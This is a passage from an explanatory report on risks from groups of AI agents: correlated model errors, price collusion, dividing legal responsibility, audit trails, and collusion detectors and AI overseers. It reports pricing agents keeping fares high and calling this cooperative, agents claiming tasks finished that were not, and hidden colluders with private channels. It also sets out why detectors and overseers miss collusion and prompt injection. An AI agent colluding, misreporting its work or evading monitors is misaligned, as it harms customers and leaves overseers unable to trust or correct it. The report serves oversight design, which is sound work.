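| 1 (all fail together) | 10 | 99 |

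A correlation of just 0.1 makes the variation ten times as large, because it links every agent to 999 others.

Lee's experiment shows how alike copies of a model can be. Gemini agents always started with a price of exactly 3.00 and Claude agents with exactly 2.50, in 220 cases each, although the models' settings allowed their answers to vary. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers settled at 3.00, and each earned less than half what it would have under competition. In their notes, the agents described this outcome as stable and cooperative.

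Shared models also weaken safety checks. Suppose Ana's operator has a second agent check the dates, and each agent misreads them 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both get the dates wrong in one booking out of 10,000. If both always make the same errors, both get the dates wrong in one booking out of 100, and the second agent catches none of the first agent's mistakes.

Using a different company's model helps only partly. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. And if every agent uses the same database, a mistake in it will mislead them all, even if their models differ. An ordinary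 program that compares the ticket with Ana's written dates would be a more independent check than another language model.

### Other ways that groups of agents can fail

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists a broader set of mechanisms than those above. Besides collusion and destabilising dynamics, it includes miscoordination, conflict, network effects and selection pressures, which can also cause harm when every agent works as intended.

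Agents can miscoordinate even when they share a goal. Ana's flight agent might find a bargain for one week while her hotel agent finds one for the next. Each purchase is sensible on its own, but together they leave her without a room for her trip. Her own agent could prevent this by setting the dates before either of them buys.

Conflict is harder to avoid because each agent gains by doing something that hurts the group. Suppose five flights have 200 seats each, and 400 travellers' agents can hold seats for free while they compare fares. If each agent holds a seat on every flight, the first 200 agents take all 1,000 seats. The other 200 travellers find every flight full, although there are more than twice as many seats as people. An agent that held only one seat would give its user fewer options. The airline could reduce the incentive to hold extra seats by charging a small fee for each hold.

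Network effects occur when the connections between agents spread a problem. If a hotel agent wrongly reports that a hotel has closed, and other agents repeat this to one another, a traveller's agent may hear it from five agents and treat their reports as independent confirmations. Tracking where each claim originated would reduce this risk.

Market competition affects which agents stay in use. Bichler and colleagues found that one type of language-model agent earned 71% to 72% of the profit when it competed against standard learning algorithms, which gives sellers such as airlines a strong reason to adopt it. The agent won by undercutting its rivals, so customers benefited at first. But once every airline has replaced its old software with these agents, each will look for the set-up that earns the most against the new competition, which might be one that keeps fares high.

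The list also includes information asymmetries, such as false product descriptions; problems of commitment and trust, such as unreliable promises; and security problems, such as prompt injections. These usually involve an agent that someone has misled or attacked. The remaining category is emergent agency, in which a group of agents develops abilities or goals that no member has alone. Pricing experiments provide little evidence of this, since inertia and a habit of following rivals' prices can explain most of their results.

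## How responsibility can be divided when many agents cause a harm

When agents' combined trading makes prices jump, people lose money even though each agent may have behaved normally. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes what business ethics calls the "many hands" problem, in which so many people in a company contributed to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. Agent markets can have the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that better records won't always solve it, because some outcomes have no single point of failure.

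Companies reduce the problem with a chain of command, which settles who is responsible for a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that groups of agents lack this remedy. Ana's agent is nominally in charge of her trip but can't see how the flight agent reasons, and the flight agent picks a ticket without knowing the rest of her plans.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because nobody can fully predict what they will do. Burgess places responsibility on an agent's owner but concedes that it may be impossible to trace a decision to any particular person.

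### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on the kind of responsibility. People are causally responsible for an outcome if their actions helped bring it about. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise for it, which usually requires some knowledge and control. They are legally responsible if the law can punish them or make them pay compensation.

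*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example in which two people meet and marry because someone on a bus didn't take the empty seat between them. That passenger is causally responsible for the marriage, but nobody would hold the passenger to account for it.

The law can also make someone pay for a harm they did not cause. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) explains that when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, courts don't separately ask whether the employer caused the harm. So victims can get compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Punishment is harder to justify. A company can treat an unforeseeable loss as a cost of doing business, but it would be unjust to imprison someone for it.

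### Three sellers and one failed market

Suppose agents resell hotel vouchers in an online market that fails if they together sell 100 or more in a minute. Companies A, B and C each run one agent. In the same minute, A's agent sells 60 vouchers, and B's and C's agents sell 50 each. The market fails and other traders lose $48,000. They would have lost the same amount if the total had been 100 instead of 160.

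Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Without A's sales, the total would have been 100. Without B's, or without C's, it would have been 110. The market would still have failed in each case, so no seller is a but-for cause. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines a responsibility gap similarly, as the combinations of choices that break a rule when no single agent is responsible by a counterfactual test. If the rule is that the market must not fail, the three sellers' choices fall in such a gap.

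Yet their sales caused the failure. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts with the group, which could have avoided the outcome if its members had coordinated. Another approach, the NESS test, counts an action as a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions for the harm. A's and B's sales together were enough to break the market, but neither seller's were enough alone. The same is true of the other two pairs, so all three sellers pass the test.

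American courts have sometimes reached a similar result. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (New York, 1904), 26 mill owners each put a "merely nominal" amount of pollution into a creek and together ruined it. Robertson notes that the case against each owner would apparently have failed the but-for test. The court held them liable anyway by treating them as if they had acted together, because each knew what the combined pollution would do. That reasoning might not apply to A, B and C if they didn't know about one another's sales.

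The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American law, uses the broader idea of a "causal set". Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that this could lead courts to find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it, as with all three sellers. Weigand's worry about careless findings of causation is reasonable, but a strict but-for test would leave the traders with nobody to sue.

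### What a Shapley division measures

Even if all three sellers caused the failure, someone has to decide how much each should pay. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a result according to what each participant adds. Imagine the sellers arriving one at a time, and assign the failure to whichever one brings the total to 100:

| Order of arrival | Running total | Seller that breaks the market |
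|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60, 110, 160 | B |
| A, C, B | 60, 110, 160 | C |
| B, A, C | 50, 110, 160 | A |
| B, C, A | 50, 100, 160 | C |
| C, A, B | 50, 110, 160 | A |
| C, B, A | 50, 100, 160 | B |

Each seller breaks the market in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility, or $16,000 of the loss. A sold ten more vouchers than the others, but this doesn't increase its share, because any two sellers can break the market together and none can do so alone. If every voucher sold had instead added $300 to the loss, A's share under the same method would have been $18,000, and the others' $15,000 each.

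Friedenberg and Halpern show that only the Shapley value has certain desirable properties as a way to divide a group's blame among its members. In the standard form of the Shapley value, for example, the shares add up to the whole, and members who make identical contributions get equal shares.

This method can still give odd results. If C had sold 49 vouchers instead of 50, B and C could no longer have broken the market without A, so A's share would jump from one third to two thirds although A had done nothing differently. Using copies of an agent can also change its share. If A split its 60 sales equally among three agents and the calculation treated them as separate sellers, A's combined share would fall from 33% to 30%. A market that used this method would therefore have to group agents by operator, which requires identity binding.

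The calculation above uses only sales figures, so it measures contribution and not fault. It would give the same answer if A had deliberately crashed the market while B and C were selling vouchers for customers who had cancelled their trips. Friedenberg and Halpern consider what the group could have expected before they divide the blame, but somebody still has to establish those facts. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes another objection, that agents which contribute more to a shared task may get more of the blame.

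Dividing responsibility by contribution can still improve incentives. If A had held back, B and C would still have broken the market and would have owed $24,000 each, but A would have saved $16,000. Every seller therefore has a reason to hold back, even when doing so alone would not prevent the harm. If two of them hold back, the market does not break. This works only if agents take the charge into account. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur.

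### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that once agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. It models people and AI agents that influence one another. An agent's executive autonomy is the share of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Both range from 0 to 1, and the paper's theorem uses their product, so an agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a combined autonomy of 0.72.

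A legitimate division has to meet four requirements:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome can be responsible for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must be above a set minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to mean anything.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

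The theorem applies when people and AI agents form a feedback loop. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and a the lowest combined autonomy of any AI agent in these loops. The four requirements conflict if

a > 1 − 1/n

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. The proof has four steps:

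1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, only those members can be responsible for them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict agents that are partly unpredictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can give it a probability above 1 − a.
3. By foreseeability, no share can exceed 1 − a, so all the shares together can't exceed n × (1 − a).
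4. Completeness requires a total of 1. If n × (1 − a) is less than 1, some of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If a is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves at least 10% of the responsibility unassigned. A loop of ten has a higher threshold, 0.9, because more members share the responsibility.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example scores 0.175, far below its threshold, and their trading system scores 0.621, just below its own. They chose these figures for illustration. They also simulated 3,000 systems, but acknowledge that this tested only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real deployments.

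The foreseeability requirement is the weakest part. If a speeding driver has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian and hits one, the requirement would limit the driver's share of responsibility to 1% and leave the other 99% unassigned, even though no AI was involved. A court would readily hold the driver fully responsible.

Step 2 fails in the opposite way for common outcomes. If the voucher market breaks on 95 days out of 100, anyone who knows this can predict a failure with 95% probability without predicting what any particular agent will do. The gap can therefore depend more on how likely the harm was than on how autonomous the agents were, so the threshold is less meaningful than its formula makes it seem.

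The theorem also doesn't cover A, B and C, because their case has no feedback loop that includes a person. Tibebu and Shemtaga base their attributability requirement on the NESS test, but under their formula an agent meets it only if changing that agent's action changes the probability of the outcome, which is closer to the but-for test. If the other two sellers are certain to sell, changing one seller's action doesn't change that probability, so this requirement alone would prevent any of the three from being responsible, at any level of autonomy.

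Real institutions often do without these requirements. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, and the amount isn't reduced if the accident was unlikely. Employers can be liable for harm they didn't cause. Joint liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, so a court can compensate the victim before anyone settles how much each wrongdoer owes.

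Tibebu and Shemtaga partly accept this. They present their result as a choice between limiting autonomy, giving up the first two requirements, and giving up the last two. They cite joint liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility, and note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group to have caused the outcome. Their argument is therefore a bigger problem for assigning all blame to individuals than for compensating victims.

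Strict liability can still fall on the wrong person. A company could name an employee as the "responsible human" for thousands of agents that the employee cannot practically control. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Strict liability is easier to defend when it falls on a company that can change the system or spread the cost.

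### When a group is an agent in its own right

Another possibility is to hold the group itself responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals, and a way to process and act on them. Its members don't all have to share those beliefs or goals.

Suppose three purchasing agents have a rule to buy vouchers only if the price is low and demand is rising. They vote as follows:

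| | Is the price low? | Is demand rising? | Should the group buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group follows the majority on the first two questions, it buys, even though most members think it shouldn't. To explain the purchase, you need to know the group's procedure as well as its members' opinions.

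Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including when someone changes its circumstances. Their example is a common type of learning system with two parts, a critic that learns to predict rewards and an actor that chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part directly aims for the reward, but together they behave like one agent that does.

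The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming nothing had changed, this reduced the prediction error by 95% under a voting system designed to make people report their preferences honestly, and by 89% when each country adopted its median vote. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it increased the error by 9%. So whether a group behaves like an agent depends partly on how it makes decisions.

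Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, roughly, a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if its members keep the same decision rules however the rest of the system changes. The proof also assumes that the description of the group preserves all the distinctions in the information the group acts on.

This probably rules out treating A, B and C as one seller if each agent follows a fixed rule, such as "sell 50 vouchers when the price falls below $80". An investigator could check by stopping A's agent and watching the others. If B and C changed their strategies to make up the missing sales, and kept doing so when the investigator changed other things, it would be reasonable to treat the three as one seller with a target.

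A group that passes the test may still have no money and no way to respond to a court. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that people might intuitively see a school of fish avoiding a predator as a collective agent, but a school of fish can't pay damages or answer a lawsuit.

### How far the comparison with corporations goes

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests corporate law as a model for holding groups of AI agents responsible, because the law can assign liability to a firm as a single legal entity instead of to its individual employees.

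The comparison with a corporation works only if someone builds an equivalent institution for the agents. A corporation has assets to pay damages, officers who can receive a court order and change what the company does, and an entry in a public register where victims can find out whom to sue. The agents of A, B and C have none of these as a group. They may never have communicated, and one of them may have shut down before anyone complains.

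*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would have legal personality like any company, but AI agents would run it and identifiable people would own it. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate identifying it, so a court could trace the act to the A-corp and its owners. The owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

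Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become well organised without anyone inspecting every agent inside them. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so an A-corp's managers would share control only with agents they trusted. An A-corp that paid damages would have less left for its goals, so its managers would have a reason to avoid harm. A-corps with poor controls would eventually run out of resources.

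This prediction is plausible but untested. An A-corp that is nearly bankrupt, or has almost finished its task, has little to lose from a lawsuit. An A-corp might also harm many people before its lack of controls causes it to fail.

If one A-corp ran all three voucher agents, responsibility would not need to be divided. The A-corp would have sold 160 vouchers, and the market would have survived without those sales, so they would be a but-for cause of the harm. If each agent belonged to a separate A-corp, the court could identify all three defendants, but no single defendant's sales would be a but-for cause. Registration makes it easier to find the parties but doesn't determine what each one owes.

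### Who should pay for the failed market

The main options would divide the $48,000 as follows, supposing that the pool has 100 operators who contribute equally:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Up to $48,000 | Up to $48,000 | Up to $48,000 | Nothing |
| Liability by share of sales | $18,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | Nothing |
| Operator pool | $480 | $480 | $480 | $46,560 |
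| Marketplace liability | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $48,000 |

Under **joint liability**, the traders could collect the full $48,000 from A, but not more than once. A could then ask B and C to contribute. This protects the traders if B is bankrupt, since A and C have to cover its part. However, Robertson reports that many jurisdictions have limited the rule, so some defendants pay only in proportion to their fault.

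Joint liability also requires that each defendant did something wrong and helped cause the harm. Private Law Theory's *Damages*, an abstract of a talk by Anthony Sebok, explains that under the Third Restatement, a wrongdoer can't escape liability just because another cause was sufficient for the same harm at the same time. That rule helps when each cause was sufficient alone, but no seller here could have broken the market alone. Selling 50 vouchers also isn't wrongful unless some rule forbids it. Joint liability is therefore better suited to companies that collude or ignore a trading limit.

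Courts developed **market-share liability** for cases where victims can't tell which company made the product that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let women harmed by a drug their mothers took recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. Robertson leaves market-share liability out of a summary of exceptions to the usual causation rules, citing the Restatement's view that it is declining in significance.

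The voucher market's records show who sold what, so the original reason for the rule doesn't apply here. But the rule is simple to calculate, and it avoids the sudden jumps of a Shapley division. If C sold 49 vouchers instead of 50, everyone's bill would barely change. The court would have to use sales during the minute of the failure, because if it used each company's share of the year's trade, a company that sold nothing that minute could have to pay.

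An **operator pool** collects money from operators in advance and pays victims without first working out who caused the loss. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using insurance this way because responsibility for collective decisions is so hard to establish. As with compulsory insurance for Ana's ticket, the traders would be paid even if A, B and C had all closed. Equal contributions would charge a careful operator as much as a reckless one, so the pool could instead base premiums on how many vouchers an operator's agents can sell in a minute. It could also refuse to cover agents without adequate controls.

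**Marketplace liability** makes the operator of the voucher market pay. The operator can see the total, which A, B and C may not be able to see, and could have stopped sales at 99. The market would then have survived, so the operator's failure to set a limit is a but-for cause even though no seller's conduct is. The operator could recover the cost of compensation through its fees and charge more to sellers that create more risk.

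This seems the best rule for the voucher market, although it might encourage the marketplace to block harmless trades as a precaution. It works less well when trading is spread across several marketplaces. If two marketplaces each handle 80 of the 160 sales and the same hotels' vouchers trade on both, neither can see that the total has passed 100. Some blockchain markets have no company in charge. In those cases, a pool with risk-based premiums is more likely to pay the traders, but somebody would have to require operators to join before trading.

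## How collective behaviour can be monitored

A pool or a marketplace can charge riskier operators more only if somebody can see what their agents do together. In the voucher market, each seller's records look normal, and only the marketplace can see that the sales add up to 160.

Ana's trip leaves similarly scattered records:

| Company | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's operator | Her request, and her agent's messages to the flight and hotel agents | How the flight agent chose a fare |
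| The flight agent's company | The job it received and its conversation with the airline | Ana's original request |
| The airline | That conversation and the sale | What Ana wanted, and what other airlines sold |
| The credential provider | The payment | Which week she was supposed to fly |

Tomašev and colleagues warn that there may be no one with access to the state of a whole system of agents, because many different people and organisations control the agents. Even complete logs from every company would help little until someone could connect them.

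### Following one purchase across companies

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a case much like Ana's. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. The user gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket and can't tell which agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

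One proposal is an audit trail, a record of who did what and under whose authority, which others can check afterwards. Each company writes entries about its own part of the job. All the entries contain the same trace identifier, a code that the agents pass along with their requests, and each entry also refers to the previous one.

Suppose the flight agent buys Ana the $590 ticket for the wrong week. The trail might look like this:

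| Entry | Who writes it | Follows | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interaction | Ana's operator | – | Ana asks for 10 to 17 May and approves a $2,000 budget |
| 2. Delegation | Ana's operator | 1 | The flight agent may spend up to $900 on a return ticket for 10 to 17 May |
| 3. Interaction | The flight agent's company | 2 | The flight agent asks for 10 to 17 May, and the selling agent offers 17 to 24 May for $590 |
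| 4. Action | The airline | 3 | The airline sells a ticket for 17 to 24 May |

An entry also lists the time, the agent that acted, the person it acted for, and the permission in force. Other entries record changes in permission, for example when Ana raises the limit or cancels it. An auditor can use these entries to work out what the flight agent was allowed to do at any moment.

The auditor starts with the sale and works backwards. The dates are right in entries 1 and 2, and the flight agent asked for the right week in entry 3, so the mistake was accepting the counteroffer. If entry 2 had contained the wrong dates, Ana's own agent would have been at fault.

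The airline writes entry 4 from the request it received, whatever the flight agent later reports. This is a useful safeguard because some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. But the trail is for checking afterwards what happened, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's design does not cover using it to block a bad purchase.

### What a hash chain reveals

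An audit trail is weak evidence if a company can quietly rewrite its own entries. Hash-chaining makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that computes the hash, and hₙ is the hash of entry n. If the airline alters entry 4 in its log, h₄ changes, which changes h₅ and every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can recalculate the chain and find that the result no longer matches their copy.

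If nobody outside the airline has a copy, the airline can alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore suggest registering important entries with a transparency log, a register that only allows additions and returns a signed receipt. The airline then can't deny that an entry existed, or show different histories to different auditors. *IETF Agent Audit Trail* (Cowper, 2026) describes another draft, which would set a common format for hash-chained records of agents' actions but was due to expire in September 2026.

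A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when someone wrote it, or that an event was never logged. If the selling agent promises a free checked bag and the airline doesn't log the promise, the chain is still valid. Events can also go missing from a log by accident. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a system may halt, overwrite old entries or stop logging when its log runs out of space.

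Microsoft's *Audit Layer*, a design for agent software, deals with accidental gaps in the record by recording each action before the agent attempts it and blocking the action if the recording fails. A broken log could therefore stop Ana's agent from cancelling a bad booking. The design also doesn't address software that bypasses the recording step.

Comparing two companies' logs can expose some omissions. If the flight agent's log contains a message to the airline and the airline's log has no matching entry, at least one log is wrong. But Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in every role conspiring to hide it.

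### The AUDIT session

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on these problems. Kühlewind argued in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture part of what agents do, but companies have no common way to connect the parts. The IETF declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session took place at its San Francisco meeting in November.

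The IETF session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, where people discuss whether a problem deserves a working group. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. The use cases came from consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and people who need to audit audio and text.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft distinguishes logs from audit trails. A log typically records an isolated event, such as "payment executed". An audit trail connects that event to what the user wanted, who approved it and how authority reached the agent that paid. By this standard, AP2's mandates and receipts are more than a log but less than a full audit trail, because they connect the payment to Ana's approval but leave out the flight agent.

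The IETF does not appear to have published a decision on a working group by early December. The architecture is still an individual draft, so no company has to follow it.

### Looking for patterns in a market

Audit trails are most useful after someone complains, but travellers are unlikely to complain about a fare that every airline has raised. Somebody therefore has to look for patterns across many sales.

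Monitoring can start with prices, but a high fare may only reflect expensive fuel or a busy week. A better sign of collusion is how sellers react to one another, for example if rivals punish a price cut and then return to the old price. That test would have caught Calvano and colleagues' learning programs but missed many of Lee's language-model agents, which kept prices high and seldom punished price cuts. Reading what agents write about their decisions may not help either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) concludes that a regulator could not detect collusion from pricing agents' written reasoning.

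A more basic flaw in checking sellers or bidders one at a time is that collusion may be visible only in the relationship between their actions. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that bidders can coordinate profitably while each one's bids, viewed alone, look exactly like those of an honest competitor. Collecting more data on one bidder would not reveal this coordination.

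Comparing bidders with one another creates a different problem, because honest bidders' bids also rise and fall together when they respond to the same news. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. The honest bidders were already so closely correlated that a test with a 5% false positive rate could detect only very strong coordination, and a longer record would not have helped. Even at that rate, a test comparing every pair of sellers in a market of 40 would wrongly flag up to 39 of the 780 pairs.

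**Concentration** is easier to measure. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose ten agents each make a tenth of the sales. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, which suggests a competitive market. If one operator runs six of the agents, the index by operator is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. If eight of the ten use the same model and the other two share another, the index by model is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A fault in one model could then affect 80% of sales, even though ten agents are selling.

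The index therefore depends heavily on how you count. Xu and colleagues worked out that 40 bidding identities in their auction data belonged to 23 operators, and counting by operator more than tripled the index. They argue that regulators should count independent decision-makers, since the data can't separate a conspiracy from one company lawfully using several identities. A high index doesn't prove wrongdoing, but a market's supervisor can use it to see where a shared failure would do most damage. To calculate it by model, the supervisor would need operators to report which models they use and any changes.

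**Bursts of linked transactions** are the third signal. If vouchers normally sell at 20 a minute and buyers act independently, 60 sales in a minute would almost never happen by chance. But agents that share a model or data source don't act independently, so an ordinary hotel promotion could easily produce 60 sales. A useful detector would also check whether the buyers have the same operator or source of funds, as Ling and colleagues did with x402 wallets.

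In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest mapping which agents deal with each other and watching for stable, tightly connected groups, because they worry that such a group could gain abilities that no member has alone. The same map could help find a ring of agents that rate one another highly.

### How well detectors work on language models

The most careful test of collusion detectors on language-model agents, Mohsin and Rahman's *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), simulated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews rather than a market. In the committees, three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted for either a fair option or one that a secret group of colluders wanted. The colluders had private instructions and, if there were at least two of them, a private channel.

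Some detectors read only what the agents wrote in public. Others were probes, small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal calculations. Earlier studies had reported nearly perfect results for probes, but every colluder in those studies had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion.

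Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received an instruction to collude and refused it. One detector, rebuilt from a published design, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that had refused. A real market would need a detector that better distinguishes the two groups, because an agent that rejects a criminal proposal should not get the same treatment as one that accepts it.

When the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of the discussions without collusion, the detectors caught these shares of attempts before the vote:

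| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | 45% |

The public reader did badly mainly because it had little to read. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued in public for the group's option before the vote. A simple rule that used only the votes was almost perfect, but it could be applied only after the group had made its decision. A live alarm caught 93% at the same false-alarm rate, much better than either detector in the table, but it did so mostly by detecting who had received the instruction.

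Probes also worked when the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model and gave it no instruction. A probe scored a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen honest agent 99.5% of the time. However, the probes may have been detecting other traces of the training rather than the goal itself.

These error rates don't transfer directly to markets, where collusion may involve no instruction or secret channel. A probe also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the company running the model has but an airline or a marketplace usually does not. Agents might also communicate in ways that monitors miss.

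### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a market handles 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms, or 9%, are real. The false-alarm rate makes far more difference to this figure than the share of harm that the detector catches:

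| Harmless transactions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

A detector with the error rates of Mohsin and Rahman's 45% probe would do much worse in this market. It would raise 45 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so reviewers would have to check about 220 alarms for each true one.

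With the better detector, if each alarm takes ten minutes to check, a day's alarms take 183 hours, or the full working day of 23 people. These reviewers would see about ten false alarms for every real one, so they would soon expect each alarm to be false. If they carelessly dismissed half of the real cases, the system would catch only about 50 of the 100 harmful transactions, although the detector flags 99.

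Grouping related alarms would help reviewers. If 60 of them involve agents run by one operator, a reviewer can examine the operator once and see a pattern that no single transaction would show. The market could also send human reviewers only the cases with a large possible loss, and automatically ask the buyer to confirm small ones.

Reviewers also need a way to find out what the detector misses. Random checks are almost useless, because only one harmful transaction remains among the nearly 999,000 that the detector passed. A check of 1,000 of them would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Reviewers would learn more by planting known bad transactions and counting how many the detector catches, but only about the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

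### Automated overseers and their blind spots

Because people can't watch agents in real time, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) proposes layers of oversight. In the first layer, automated overseers monitor the agents as fast as the agents act. Above them, people handle the cases that need human judgement.

In the example above, an AI overseer could check the 1,100 alarms before any person sees them. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. People would receive about 89 true alarms and 50 false ones, which three reviewers could handle in a day, but ten more harmful transactions would get through.

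That calculation assumes that the overseer's errors are unrelated to the detector's. If both mistake the same harmless pattern for fraud, the overseer will confirm the false alarms and people will have nearly as much to check as before. It is more serious if the overseer shares the *agents'* errors, because then there is no alarm and people never learn that anything went wrong. For example, a prompt injection that fools an agent could also fool an overseer that reads the same web page.

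Kim, Garg and colleagues' comparison of models suggests that an overseer from another company may still share the agents' errors. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which three independently developed models made strongly correlated forecasting errors. In their own bidding experiment, however, different models did not bid alike, though two copies of one model with different instructions did slightly. How much independence a second supplier provides probably depends on the task.

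In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, the safety of individual agents, monitoring and regulation. They expect the layers to be robust together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. It is therefore better for the layers to use different methods and information than to have one language model check another. For example, an ordinary program is enough to add up voucher sales. An overseer that does need a language model should see the airline's own record of the sale, not just the agent's summary of it.

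### Who may see the data

This monitoring works better with more data, but much of the data is sensitive. If the airline could read the whole audit trail, it would learn that Ana was willing to pay $900. A live feed of every airline's private offers would help a supervisor look for collusion, but if the airlines could also see it, they would notice each other's price cuts sooner and have less reason to cut their own. The supervisor should therefore see the feed live, and the public should see only totals, after a delay.

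Without safeguards, an audit trail reveals roughly how large a job is and who has worked on it. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and to scout for attacks. They suggest several ways to limit what the trail reveals. A company can register only the hash of a conversation and keep the text in its own records, although this still reveals that an interaction took place and when. If the text is easy to guess, such as a fare, the company also needs to add random characters before hashing it, or an outsider could try every likely fare until one matched. When a request leaves a company, the company can replace the list of earlier agents with a code that only it can translate.

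These measures would ease Flanagan's worry about services that piece together a person's activities. But, like separate identifiers for each company, they could also prevent a detector from linking forty purchases to a single operator. One compromise is to give a market's supervisor a stable code for each operator, along with the time, the quantity and the model used, but no names or conversations. The supervisor could then spot 160 voucher sales in a minute and see whether they came from three operators or one. This data would not show that Ana's ticket is for the wrong week, but she can report that herself and let an auditor open the records of that one purchase.

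The supervisor would still know how much every operator trades, which is information any competitor would like to have. If the supervisor also runs the marketplace and sells vouchers on it, operators have good reason to want an independent body to hold the data.

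## How people can intervene, stop and reverse agents' transactions

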